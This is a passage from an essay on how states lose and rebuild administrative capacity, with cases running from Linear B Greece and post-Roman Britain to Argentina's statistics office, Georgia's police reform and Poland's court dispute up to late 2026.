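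This also explains why continuity helped in 1945 and could do harm in Odell's cases. German and Japanese clerks had no territory and would serve whoever ran the ministry, while a warlord or provincial governor stood to lose soldiers and income from reunification.

### Four centuries without writing

Greece lost the practice of keeping written administrative records after about 1200 BCE. Until then, palaces such as those at Pylos, Mycenae and Knossos had kept detailed accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. The tablets list flocks of sheep, rations for textile workers, bronze issued to smiths and the flax that each village owed. The scribes did not bake the tablets, apparently because they needed them only for a year or so. Many survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them.

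Within a few decades the palaces had burned and nobody was using Linear B. Greeks began to write again in the eighth century BCE, in an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians, but they did not immediately use it for administration. The earliest alphabetic texts are mostly names, dedications and lines of verse, and the oldest surviving written law, from Dreros in Crete, dates from about 650 BCE.

The loss was so complete partly because there were so few scribes. Specialists can distinguish the handwriting of only a few dozen at Pylos. As far as anyone knows, they wrote little except accounts, so they had no reason to teach the script once the palace stores were gone. Like an inspectorate with no trainers left, the system could restart only with outside help. Greek-speakers on Cyprus, by contrast, kept using a related script for centuries.

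Archaeologists see the decline in fewer and smaller settlements, fewer imports, simpler buildings and the absence of new palaces. Anthony Snodgrass, in *The Dark Age of Greece* (1971), described a poor and isolated society. Later excavations have made that picture less bleak. At Tiryns, people enlarged the lower town after the palace fell. At Lefkandi, around 950 BCE, the inhabitants constructed a building almost 50 metres long over graves that contained gold and imported objects. The Greek language survived, and so did gods such as Zeus and Poseidon, whose names already appear on the tablets. Scholars who emphasise such continuities prefer the term "transformation" to "collapse".

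Both descriptions are accurate, one of Greek society, which changed and continued, and the other of palace administration, which ended. Political titles reflect this difference. The *wanax*, who had ruled from the palace, disappeared from political life. *Basileus*, which in the tablets meant a minor local figure, became the title of later Greek kings, presumably because local leaders were the only ones left.

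### Britain after the Romans

A similar dispute surrounds the end of Roman rule in Britain, around 410. The Roman state had taxed land and spent much of the money on soldiers and officials, who bought food and goods. Regular shipments of new coins stopped in the first years of the fifth century. Within a generation or so, people had stopped using coins as everyday money, the large pottery workshops had closed, and the towns had lost most of their inhabitants.

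Different functions recovered at different speeds. English kings struck gold coins from about 630. Silver pennies became common later that century, when new trading towns grew at London, Southampton and Ipswich. Taxation took much longer. Early kings travelled between their estates and lived on food that the surrounding farms owed them. A general land tax in coin appeared only around 1000, when kings had to pay Viking armies.

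Some of the lost skills had to come from abroad. According to the monk and historian Bede, when Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth in 674, he sent to Gaul for masons who could build a stone church in the Roman manner, and then for glassmakers, who taught their craft to the English. They were able to teach it because glassmaking had never entirely stopped in Gaul.

Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), argued from pottery, coins and buildings that material life in Britain fell even below its pre-Roman level. Other scholars stress continuity. Pollen samples from many areas show that farmers kept most of the land clear of forest, and in the west people still carved Latin inscriptions and imported wine from the Mediterranean. Farmers who no longer paid Roman taxes may even have welcomed the change. But none of the evidence for continuity suggests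 that anyone still had the administrative capacity to tax the whole province.

In Gaul, the survival of records and officials delayed the loss of the Roman tax system but did not prevent it. The first Frankish kings inherited a working system, and around 580 their successors were still trying to update its registers. Gregory of Tours, a bishop at the time, describes how a crowd in Limoges seized the new registers and burned them. Kings also granted more and more exemptions, and they needed the tax less because they rewarded soldiers with land instead of pay. The tax faded away over the next century or so.

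### Trust along a vanished border

Habits can also survive after the state has gone. The Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central and eastern Europe from Vienna, broke up in 1918. Its old border now runs through Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro, so people living near each other under the same laws and national government may have ancestors who lived under different empires. Historians generally think Habsburg officials were more honest and competent than those of the neighbouring Russian and Ottoman empires.

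Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, in *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, used this border to test whether the old administration still affects how people deal with the state. As Becker and Woessmann (2013) explain in *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, the study used a 2006 household survey to compare people who lived within 200 kilometres of each other on opposite sides of the line. Those on the Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to bribe them. A separate survey of firms also found more trust in the courts on that side.

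The effect disappeared when the border was moved 100 kilometres in either direction in the analysis, which suggests that trust does not simply rise as one travels west. The two sides also showed no significant differences in altitude, medieval town size or access to medieval trade routes, which makes it less likely that they already differed before Habsburg rule. People on the Habsburg side were no more trusting of other people in general, or of the president and parliament, so the legacy seems to concern only the local offices that citizens deal with in person.

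*History matters*, a study of the Croatian economy, reports that the Habsburg side of most of the border with the Ottoman Empire was a military zone called the Military Frontier. Many people near that part of the border therefore had ancestors who lived under army administration, which makes it harder to credit the result to honest civil servants. This complication does not affect the stretch of border that faced Russia.

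It is also not known how the habits survived. Wars and expulsions moved so many people during the twentieth century that parents were probably not the only ones who passed the habits on. Becker and Woessmann suggest that schools, the quality of local officials and repeated dealings within each community may have helped. Honest dealing may rest on shared expectations, as obedience to a court does, and newcomers to a town soon learn them.

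This persistence is encouraging for recovery only where the surviving habits are good. A new government on the Habsburg side would start with citizens more willing to use its courts, while one on the other side would face lower expectations that might remain even if it replaced the staff. The effect did not depend on how long the Habsburgs had ruled a place, so perhaps a fairly short period of decent administration can have a lasting influence. But both sides had working states when they were compared in 2006, so the results cannot show whether trust would survive a century without courts.

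### Prehistoric populations

History offers too few cases to give a typical recovery time, but archaeology offers a much larger sample. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. It used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population, since more people leave more charcoal, bones and other datable remains. It counted a downturn whenever the index fell clearly below the growth curve fitted to that region.

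The median downturn lasted 98 years. About 30% lasted 50 years or less, while 29 of the 154 lasted more than 500. A downturn in this study ends when the index re-enters the range that the growth curve predicts. In 86% of cases, the index was still lower at that point than when the downturn began. About 40% had regained at least 90% of the starting level, and a new downturn often interrupted recovery in the rest. Full recovery therefore usually took longer than the downturn itself, if it happened at all.

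Riris and colleagues also report that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered from them more fully. They suggest that survivors may have learned from each crisis and passed the knowledge on. But part of the association may come from how they measured frequency, which was to divide each downturn's place in the region's sequence by its length. A region's fourth downturn would score 100 per thousand years if it lasted 40 years, but 10 if it lasted 400. Short downturns therefore count as frequent almost by definition, and they are probably shallower too.

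Even a perfect count of people would be a poor measure of administrative capacity. In post-Roman Britain, farmers worked the fields for centuries without anyone to tax them in coin. Conversely, the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348–50, but the royal treasury kept collecting taxes, and within three years parliament passed a new law to hold down wages. Riris and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not isolate political complexity, and they name loss of literacy as a different kind of indicator. Most of the populations they studied had no writing or officials.

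### Which cases people remember

The eight cases in the table are not a random sample, so their average recovery time would mean little. Germany and Japan are famous for how well they recovered, and post-palatial Greece and post-Roman Britain for how much they lost. Germany and Japan had also been among the most capable states in the world before the war. Fewer books have been written about states that lost some capacity and regained it ten years later.

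Scholars who study collapse also introduce biases when they select their samples. Gledhill observes that his field has a "violence bias" because researchers usually choose cases with a lot of fighting. He points to Albania, where the state stopped functioning as communist rule ended in 1991 but little collective violence followed. Samples built around wars omit such cases and may make the loss of capacity look more destructive than it usually is. Riris and colleagues left out regional studies that reported no downturns, so their sample cannot show how often populations avoided them.

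A different error is to calculate the typical recovery time only from completed recoveries, which leaves out states such as Somalia and makes the estimate too short. Suppose that five states collapse at the same time, and three recover after 5, 10 and 20 years while two have still not recovered after 35. The average for the three that recovered is less than 12 years. The average for all five is at least 21 years, and the exact figure is not yet known.

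States that cease to exist are also hard to count. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795, and it did not return as a state until 1918. The Poles lost control of their administration for those 123 years, but most of its functions continued under foreign rulers, whose officials collected taxes and ran courts in Polish towns for most of that time.

A fairer sample would include every state that suffered a particular shock, so that failures count as much as successes. The fifteen republics of the Soviet Union, for example, all lost their central government at the end of 1991. Estonia had an administration good enough to join the European Union by 2004, while Georgia and Tajikistan went through civil wars. However, the republics had shared a government for decades, so other collapsed states may not resemble them.

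## Why some administrations stay weak for decades

Most weak states have never collapsed. They have ministries, budgets and staff, and many have been reforming their administration with foreign help since independence, but they still cannot reliably return a letter or get medicine to a village clinic. A state is in a capability trap when its ability to implement policy stays weak despite repeated reform. A country rebuilding after a loss can also fall into this trap, reopening its offices but getting little work done.

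### Reforms that change only the form

In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) describe how reform can go on for decades without improving anything. They leave aside the root causes of weakness, which they think differ from country to country.

An administration can stay weak through isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a working institution without gaining its function. For example, a government that wants to stop its officials from overpaying for roads might copy a richer country's procurement agency on its donors' advice. Within a year, it passes a law, opens an office and sends the staff on courses. The donors can easily check all this, so they call the reform a success and pay for the next stage. It is much harder to check whether roads have become cheaper, and nobody's funding depends on the answer.

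Because the new agency looks like the one it was copied from, the government gives it the same work, such as reviewing every large contract under a long set of rules. The staff fall behind, contractors pay to skip the queue, and officials learn that nobody expects them to follow the rules. Pritchett and colleagues call this "premature load bearing" and argue that it can leave an organisation weaker than before. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) gives an example from customs, where revenue stopped rising once official tariff rates passed a certain level.

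When an agency fails, its sponsors usually blame the execution and prescribe more training or a better law. They don't ask whether the design suited the country, so the next attempt repeats the mistake. The staff who worked on the first attempt may also have moved to other posts by then. In 2010 the World Bank expected its staff to change country or sector after three to seven years.

A lack of money or educated staff does not seem enough to explain why these states stay weak. Andrews and colleagues point out that efforts to build government capability cost $40 billion to $50 billion in the 1980s alone. The average adult's schooling in developing countries has also risen from about two years to seven, without a matching improvement in administration. This makes mimicry a more plausible explanation, but does not prove that it causes the stagnation.

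Copying can work. Pritchett and colleagues accept that a vaccine works much the same everywhere, and the Japanese lords who copied each other's land surveys in the 1500s gained power from them. A lord risked losing his domain to a neighbour if his survey existed only on paper, but a procurement agency may keep its budget even if it achieves nothing.

### Extrapolating to the year 2261

To find out how common such traps are, Andrews and colleagues scored 102 historically developing countries on their ten-point scale and estimated how fast each had changed since 1996.

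| Group in 2012 | Countries | Declining since 1996 | Would become strong by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak (below 2.5) | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Weak (2.5 to 4) | 32 | 26 | 0 |
| Middle (4 to 6.5) | 45 | 31 | 8 |
| Strong (above 6.5) | 8 | 3 | Already strong |

Of the 49 weak and very weak states, 36 were declining. The eight strong states were Chile, South Korea, Singapore, the Bahamas and four small oil producers, and their combined population was smaller than Vietnam's.

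The last column comes from a simple extrapolation. If S is a country's score in 2012 and g is its average change per year, the time it needs to become strong is

t = (6.5 − S) / g

Bangladesh scored 3.26 and was gaining 0.013 points a year, so gaining the 3.24 points it still needed to become strong would take 3.24 / 0.013 = 249 years, until 2261. Andrews and colleagues give 244 years, presumably because they used a less rounded growth rate. Of the 94 countries that were not already strong, 67 had negative growth and would never become strong at that rate. The three very weak states that would become strong by 2100 were Niger, Guinea-Bissau and Liberia. All three had rebounded from extremely low scores, and two had been declining again since 2006.

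Andrews and colleagues stress, with good reason, that these figures are not forecasts. Bangladesh gained a fifth of a point in 16 years, which is small relative to the indices' wide margins of error, and many of the declines in the table may also be noise.

The results also depend on the choice of index. The growth rates average two series, the World Bank's, whose global mean was fixed at the time, and the risk-guide series, in which the average country lost 0.046 points a year. If that decline came only from stricter rating, every country's combined growth rate would be about 0.023 points too low. Correcting for this would cut Bangladesh's wait from 249 years to 90 and erase the recorded declines of India (0.022 points a year) and China (0.015).

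Capability can also fall much faster than it rises in most countries. Argentina's score in the risk-guide series fell from 6.8 to 4.8 between 2000 and 2012. Only a tenth of the countries improved by more than 0.032 points a year, and at that pace it would take 62 years to gain two points. Argentina is, however, an extreme case on a single index.

Andrews and colleagues also estimate average growth without growth data, by dividing a country's total gain since independence by the number of years elapsed. Guatemala has been independent since 1839 and scored 3.43 in 2012. If it began at 2.5, roughly the lowest score at which a state can hold its territory, it gained an average of about 0.005 points a year over those 173 years.

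This is better evidence of slowness than the sixteen-year trends, but the average could hide large gains and losses along the way. A 1996 World Bank assessment, which Andrews and colleagues quote, concluded that most African countries had better capacity at independence than thirty years later. If that is right, many of these states lost capacity and have not regained it, rather than growing slowly from nothing.

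### The picture since 2016

Pritchett (2025), in *Exits from the Four-Lane Highway to National Development*, extends the data to 2022 with a focus on Asia, using only World Bank indicators on a scale from 1 to 100. He also includes regulatory quality, which he and his colleagues had earlier left out because it measures the quality of a state's policies, not how well it implements them.

On this measure, China and Vietnam each gained about 8 points after 1996, India gained 4.6 and Indonesia almost 12. The 2016 study had recorded declines in China, Vietnam and India. Bangladesh gained less than one point. Economic growth did not reliably improve administration, since four of the 13 Asian countries that had long booms ended them with lower scores.

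India's result surprised Pritchett, who had once called it a "flailing" state. India gained 0.75 points a year between 2012 and 2022. At that pace it would reach about 74 by 2050, the level of a rich country today. Its average pace since 1996 was only 0.18 points a year, which would bring it to about 58. Under the 2016 calculation, it would never have become strong. Extrapolating from good years is risky, as Myanmar shows. Its score rose enormously from 2004 to 2018 but had fallen steeply by 2022.

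Pritchett responds to the objection that the World Bank's scores are only relative by arguing that falling behind the most capable states is a problem in itself. This is a fair answer if the question is whether countries are catching up, but a state can fall behind others even while its own performance improves.

The number of years in any of these projections is unreliable. The claim that most weak states improve slowly, if at all, is better supported, because it also rests on the fact that many are still weak after generations of independence. Pritchett also conjectures that revolutions and similar upheavals often destroy institutions much faster than they make new ones possible.

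### The towns that became capitals

An index that starts in 1996 does not include the founding of most states. *The Dynamic Consequences of State-Building* (Chambru, Henry and Marx, 2021) covers a much longer period in France.

Before the Revolution, a French villager might have to pay taxes in one town and go to court in another. In 1790 the National Assembly replaced this patchwork with 83 departments, each with a capital that people could reach within a day. In some departments no town was the obvious choice, and rival towns lobbied so hard that the Assembly let the offices rotate between them or left the decision to a local vote. Moving the staff and papers was expensive, and in September 1791 the Assembly ordered the offices to stay wherever they happened to be.

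Chambru and colleagues compared the winning and losing towns among 50 candidates in 17 departments. The two groups were very similar before the reform, differing significantly in only one of 20 characteristics, which included population and access to markets. The choice was not entirely random, however. The winners were on average 16 kilometres closer to the centre of their department, and a few capitals moved again during the 1790s. In the journal version, Chambru, Henry and Marx (2024) call the choice only "plausibly exogenous", meaning that it probably did not depend on the towns' prospects.

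Residents of the new capitals felt the state's demands before its benefits. By 1815 the capitals were 38 percentage points more likely than their rivals to have a land register for taxation, and they had more police, courts and prisons. Their lead in schools and hospitals was still small and uncertain. Their populations pulled ahead only from the 1850s, and their lead in banks and patents also became clear in the second half of the century. Marx told the American Economic Association in *The process of state building and long-run growth* (2024) that the revolutionaries who fought for their town to become a capital did not live to see the benefits. By 1914 the capitals had about 40% more inhabitants than their rivals, and civil servants and their families accounted for roughly a third of the difference.

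Part of this delay had nothing to do with administration, because railway stations were among the main things the capitals later gained, and nobody could have built one in 1815. But schools and hospitals already existed then, and the capitals were slow to gain those too. The study also compares towns with each other, so some of the capitals' growth may have been drawn away from rival towns.

State builders face a political problem because taxation and policing expand long before most benefits arrive. Andrews and colleagues dismiss three-year and five-year plans for building capability as wishful thinking. In France, the new capitals had more tax collectors and police after 25 years, but few other benefits. Marx suggests that governments should also provide something simple that people value early on, such as rubbish collection, to keep their support.

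### Georgia replaces its traffic police

Georgians saw their police improve within about two years. In a 2003 survey, 70% of respondents thought most or almost all police officers were corrupt, according to *Police reform in Georgia*. Improving Police's *More on Georgian Police Reforms* (2012) reports that officers earned 80 to 90 lari a month, yet applicants paid bribes of $4,000 to $6,000 to enter the main police academy. The applicants presumably expected to recover the money from the public.

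Mikheil Saakashvili became president of Georgia in 2004, after the Rose Revolution. His reformers thought that honest recruits would soon pick up their colleagues' corrupt habits, so replacing officers a few at a time would fail. *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, a World Bank book, describes how they debated firing all 16,000 traffic police overnight. Some worried about accidents, but the reformers decided that the old force had never made the roads safer.

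In July 2004 Georgia's government abolished the traffic police and then built a new patrol police. Accounts of how many officers lost their jobs range from about 16,000 to 30,000, the Centre for Public Impact's figure, perhaps because they count different branches. Pay rose to between 350 and 500 lari in October. The government also built about 80 glass-fronted police stations. By the end of 2006 it had dismissed every uniformed officer in the country, according to a Princeton case study quoted in Improving Police's *An Unusual Experience of Police Reform* (2012).

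The Centre for Public Impact reports that the new police force became one of the best-regarded institutions in Georgia. Osmanov notes in *Police Reform in Georgia* that the country rose in Transparency International's corruption ranking from at best 124th of 133 in 2003 to 68th of 178 in 2010. The ranking reflects opinions about corruption in the whole country, and the government was reforming much else, so police reform can explain only part of the rise.

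Replacing the officers made the police more honest, but the reform also did serious harm. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Police Reform in Georgia*, the new police often violated people's rights as they cracked down on crime, and the government raised some of the money for the reform by questionable means, including taking it from business owners.

Georgia could replace its traffic police so quickly partly because it lost little by dismissing officers who mostly collected bribes, whereas Iraq's purge removed managers whom the ministries needed. Recruits can also learn to patrol a road much sooner than to audit a large company, and drivers notice at once whether an officer asks for money. Like obedience to a court, honesty among officers depends partly on what they expect of each other, and a mass dismissal could change everyone's expectations at the same time.

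### Starting with a problem

In *Building State Capability*, Andrews and colleagues argue that reformers should start with a problem instead of an institution to copy. They think building state capability is usually more like travelling west from St Louis in 1804, when a traveller had to find a route along the way, than driving from there to Los Angeles with a map in 2015.

They call their method problem-driven iterative adaptation. Suppose a health ministry buys enough medicine but village clinics keep running out. The ministry's staff would first keep asking why until they found causes they could do something about, such as a lorry that leaves before the clinics have sent in their orders. Their superiors would then let a few districts break with normal procedure and try different solutions. After a few weeks, the staff would count the medicine on the shelves, drop what had failed and adjust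 the rest. Officials in other districts could learn from those whose solutions had worked. The ministry would write a formal rule or create a new office last, to preserve a practice that had already succeeded.

This approach addresses each part of the trap. Full shelves are harder to fake than a new law, and staff take on only as much as they can manage and use each failure to adjust the next attempt. Officials also gain tacit knowledge because they do the work themselves.

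There is less evidence that it works better than ordinary reform. Andrews and colleagues report that people have used such approaches even in Afghanistan, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan, which shows that the method is feasible in difficult places but not that these offices improved more than similar ones that did not use it. They say it is no "silver bullet" and acknowledge that scholars have recommended similar experiments since the 1950s with little lasting effect. This could mean that the diagnosis is wrong or that the task is too hard.

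Georgia's experience only partly supports the method. The reformers began with a problem that everyone recognised and corrected mistakes as they went, but they replaced the whole force at once instead of starting with small trials.

### Building and rebuilding

Building a working administration may be easier for a country that has had one before. Mexico, for example, had little to inherit when it became independent in 1821. The Spanish viceroys had governed with a few personal attendants, and until the late eighteenth century they had no system of provincial officials. The new government needed soldiers to collect taxes, but it couldn't pay them without tax revenue. Works in Progress' *How Mexico built a state* (2023) counts 800 revolts by 1875.

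Porfirio Díaz, who first took power in 1876, escaped this circle by making deals. He organised the government's creditors into a bank that lent it money in return for privileges, including the right to collect some taxes, and he won over potential rivals with favours. A revolution that began in 1910 overthrew him and led to ten years of fighting, but the state that followed built on what he had left and was never as weak as it had been before him.

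Works in Progress concludes that places with experience of central authority tend to re-establish it faster, but it does not systematically compare countries to support this. The quick recoveries of West Germany and Japan after 1945 fit the claim, but both countries still had most of their officials as well as the memory of a working state. Their recoveries therefore don't show how much that memory helps a country that has lost its officials.

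Memory probably helps partly by making mimicry harder. People who have dealt with a competent tax office know what to expect from a new one, and a former auditor can tell whether her successors are really checking accounts. But memories can do harm, as in Georgia, where recruits would have learned from older colleagues how to take bribes. Memories are also lost as officials retire. Anyone who began work in an African ministry at independence around 1960 would have been close to retirement when the World Bank reported its decline in 1996.

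Projections that weak states will need centuries to build capable administrations are a poor guide to how long a country like the United States would need to rebuild an agency it has recently cut, because the agency's former employees are still alive and the public remembers what it did.

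## When those in control do not want capacity restored

Former employees can rebuild an agency only if somebody with the power to rehire them wants it to work again. A country with trained people, records and money has the ability to rebuild, but its government also needs the will and the legal authority. A lack of either can look like a lack of ability. If a tax office has had no good auditors for ten years, perhaps nobody can train them, or perhaps the minister wants to protect friends from audits. A change of government helps to distinguish these cases, because an office that recovers within a year of the change probably never lost the ability.

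### Who gains from a weak institution

A ruler may depend on the support of people who owe a lot of tax and so benefit from a weak tax office. Ministers are free to do as they like when courts cannot overrule them, and the next government inherits that freedom. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, argue that this is one reason why opposition parties that promise to restore democracy often keep the powers they campaigned against. In Zambia, for example, Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency in 2021 after his predecessor had jailed him on false charges of treason. He made it legal to criticise the president, but as the economy continued to struggle, his government stopped opposition parties from organising and brought in an intrusive cybercrime law.

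The people who took over a weakened institution also stand to lose their jobs if its capacity is restored. When Maithripala Sirisena became president of Sri Lanka in 2015, he promised to limit his own powers and restore the independence of public bodies. Many of those bodies were still full of people loyal to his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, who could obstruct reform. In 2018 Sirisena tried and failed to make Rajapaksa prime minister. Firms outside government may also come to depend on an institution's absence, as private certifiers would if the state stopped inspecting factories. Path dependence then makes the institution harder to restore.

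### The emperor who stopped surveying

A ruler can also choose a weak administration even when the one he has works well. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor of China's Qing dynasty had just completed a successful survey of the empire's land. According to Broadstreet, a blog on historical political economy, he was satisfied with that year's revenue and stopped further surveys. Land taxes stayed at their 1711 level.

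A fixed tax shrinks relative to the economy as output and prices rise. If it takes a share s(0) of output at first, and the money value of output grows at a rate g each year, then after t years its share is

s(t) = s(0) / (1 + g)^t

With revenue fixed, economic growth of only 1% a year would cut tax's share of national income to a quarter of its starting level in about 140 years. In 1423 the previous dynasty, the Ming, raised about 5.5% of national income in tax, more than three times England's share. By the mid-nineteenth century the Qing raised only 1% to 2%, while Japan raised 15% to 20%. Estimates of national income this early are rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The court also stopped collecting information about what the land produced, so a later emperor who wanted more revenue would have had to start with a new survey.

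Historians disagree about why the Qing accepted this. Tuan-Hwee Sng points to the size of the empire, which made it hard for the court to control distant officials. Higher taxes might have enriched those officials and provoked a revolt without bringing the emperor much more money. Debin Ma emphasises that the Qing faced few outside threats and so had little reason to pay for a better tax service. Taisu Zhang thinks ideology mattered most. Officials believed heavy taxes had ruined farmers under the Ming, and they still believed this after harvests improved.

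Zhang's explanation fits the timing better than China's size does, since China had been large for centuries before an emperor stopped surveys just after one had succeeded. But many officials came from landowning families, which makes it hard to separate their belief in low land taxes from their interest in paying less. The explanations are also compatible, since fear of revolt may have started the freeze and the lack of a strong enemy may have let it continue.

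The consequences became clear during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, which killed at least 20 million people. The court relied on an army that the scholar-official Zeng Guofan raised in Hunan province. According to Broadstreet's summary of a study by Bai and colleagues, counties with closer personal ties to Zeng lost more men in the war and later produced new provincial and national leaders. Provincial governors paid for much of the fighting with a new tax on goods in transit and kept control of a large part of the proceeds. So China regained some ability to raise revenue in an emergency, but the people who controlled it had little reason to return it to the court.

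### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's national statistics office, INDEC, had a good reputation until January 2007, when President Néstor Kirchner's government took control of its consumer price index. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had been pressing the staff to name the shops where they recorded prices, even though the law required them to keep the names secret. The government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, and replaced her with a political appointee. Other experienced staff lost their posts or left over the following years.

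Official inflation for 2007 was 8.5%, less than half of what many private economists estimated. The low figure was convenient in an election year and saved the government money, because payments on some of its bonds rose with official inflation. Officials also used the price index to calculate how much money a family needed to escape poverty, so false prices reduced the number of families counted as poor. In 2013 the office reported that fewer than 5% of people were poor, then stopped publishing the rate.

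The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the index without the office's help. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. His inflation estimates were close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times the official figure in Argentina. A fault in the method is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same method worked in the other four countries.

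The government also tried to stop other people from measuring inflation. In 2011 Moreno fined private consultancies that published higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing the average of those estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines.

In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for supplying inaccurate data, the first time it had done so to any member. A year later the government responded with a new price index that showed much higher inflation, but the same people still controlled the statistics office, and many economists soon distrusted the new index too.

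Mauricio Macri, an opponent of the Kirchners, became president in December 2015. He appointed Jorge Todesca, an economist whose consultancy Moreno had fined, to run the office. Todesca suspended the price index and told people to use those of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis in the meantime. Bevacqua also returned, but she and Todesca disagreed about how long a reliable index would take, and she left within months. The office published a new index in June 2016. In September it reported that 32% of people were poor, and in November the IMF lifted its censure. The office had regained its basic function less than a year after Macri became president, despite almost nine years of distortion.

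Argentina's statistics office could recover so quickly because much of its capacity had survived elsewhere. Some former experts had kept working on prices at consultancies and universities. A few provinces had continued to publish their own indices, and the capital had started one. Many ordinary employees had also stayed at the office and still knew how to run a survey. Macri had the authority to replace its managers as soon as he became president.

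The missing data were harder to replace, because nobody can go back and record what bread cost in 2010. INDEC still advises treating its figures from January 2007 to December 2015 with reservations. Cavallo's prices and the provincial indices fill part of the gap, but they do not cover everything the national survey should have recorded.

### Poland's courts

Since December 2023, Poland's government has wanted to restore the independence of the courts, but it has only part of the authority it needs. The dispute began in 2015 over seats on the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional. The outgoing parliament had elected five judges, including two for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament convened. The new Law and Justice government refused to recognise any of the five and filled the seats with its own choices. In 2017 it gave parliament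 control over the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judgeships. Since 2018, thousands of judges have received posts through this council.

Donald Tusk's coalition moved quickly where ministers could act alone. Within days of taking office, it dismissed the heads of the public broadcasters. It soon brought Poland into the European Public Prosecutor's Office and began to replace the presidents of courts. Its promise of further reforms helped to release billions of euros that the European Union had withheld. Even some of these steps were legally disputed. The government dismissed the broadcasters' heads under ordinary company law, for example, although Law and Justice had given that power to a separate media council.

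Attempts to change the law itself have mostly failed because bills need the president's signature. Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked the first attempts. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party backed in the 2025 election, vetoed a bill in February 2026 that would have reversed the changes to the council.

In the autumn of 2026 parliament passed another bill, on the status of the judges whom the council had proposed. According to UA.News' *Polish Sejm approves law on judges' status*, it would have cancelled the council's proposals from 2018 to May 2026, except those for trainee judges. The judges would have returned to their previous jobs, and new competitions would have filled the vacancies. The bill passed by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions, short of the three-fifths majority (263 votes that day) needed to override a veto.

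Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 30 November. OKO.press's *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026) reports that he also appointed more of the disputed judges to important positions in the Supreme Court. These judges have careers to protect, and some of them now help decide cases about the reforms. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the government's position on the Tribunal in November.

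Delay also leaves more to repair, because the disputed judges keep deciding cases. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Poland had violated the rights of its former president Lech Wałęsa, after a new chamber of Poland's Supreme Court overturned his victory in a defamation case. The European court then paused similar cases to give the new government time. In November 2026 it resumed about 1,600 of them, according to Antena 3's *„Ne confruntăm cu Armaghedonul”*. Justice minister Waldemar Żurek expects compensation to exceed €12 million and to keep growing as those judges issue more rulings.

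### Two leaderships in one court

The government's most disputed step concerns the Tribunal itself. In 2026 parliament elected eight judges to the 15-member court, but Nawrocki refused to hear the oaths of five of them. The five took their oaths before a notary in parliament instead. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a Law and Justice appointee, did not let them work. On 30 October one of the new judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, announced that she was suspending him and his deputy for a month and taking charge. Police surrounded the building and kept both men out. By early November the Tribunal had two leaderships that did not recognise each other.

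The government has a serious legal case. In December 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that the Tribunal was not independent and impartial. The European Commission has confirmed that parliament has the right to choose the judges, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU Commission backs Poland government over constitutional court crisis*. Fakti.bg's *EC urges Nawrocki to accept eight new judges elected by Polish parliament* reports that the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, said the president may not use the oath to vet candidates.

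It is less clear that a new judge may suspend the court's president. UA.News' *ICJ criticises takeover of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* reports that the International Commission of Jurists, which defends judicial independence, criticised both the suspensions and Nawrocki's refusal to hear the oaths. The board of Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights said it saw no clear legal basis for the suspensions, and six of its eight members then resigned.

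Bianchi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which following every rule gives reformers' opponents time and many chances to block them, while breaking rules is faster but weakens respect for the law and sets a precedent. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal would normally settle a constitutional dispute, but this dispute is about who sits on it. It is therefore hard to see a lawful route that everyone would accept while the president refuses to cooperate. But if reformers break the rules, a new majority could use the same methods after the 2027 parliamentary elections to seat its own judges with police support.

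Poland has no agreement on who is a judge and whose rulings count, though it has never lacked trained judges or courtrooms. If Law and Justice and its allies win the 2027 parliamentary election, they may reverse what Prime Minister Tusk has done. If Tusk's coalition wins, President Nawrocki can still veto its laws until 2030.

### How often countries recover

Argentina's statistics office recovered within a year, but Poland's courts have not recovered after three. Political scientists have tried to count how often democracies recover, which is a different question but involves many of the same institutions. The most thorough count is *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg. It uses the institute's Electoral Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 1, to identify every substantial decline between 1900 and 2022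 and what followed.

They count a decline as substantial if the score falls by at least 0.10 in total. If a similarly substantial rise begins within five years of the decline's end, they call the whole episode a democratic turnaround. They regard democracy as restored if the final score is within 0.10 of the original, and as improved if it is above that range.

Of 204 completed declines, 98 (48%) became turnarounds. Since the mid-1990s the share has been 70% (32 of 46). Of the 98 turnarounds, 68 restored the earlier level, 23 ended higher and seven ended substantially lower. Full recovery was therefore the outcome in 91 cases, which is 93% of turnarounds but only about 45% of all completed declines.

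Bianchi and colleagues object that many of these recoveries do not last. They count only countries that returned to democracy (a score of at least 0.5). They call a recovery enduring if the score falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. By this test, most recoveries before 1994 endured, but only two of the 21 since then did.

| | Nord and colleagues | Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
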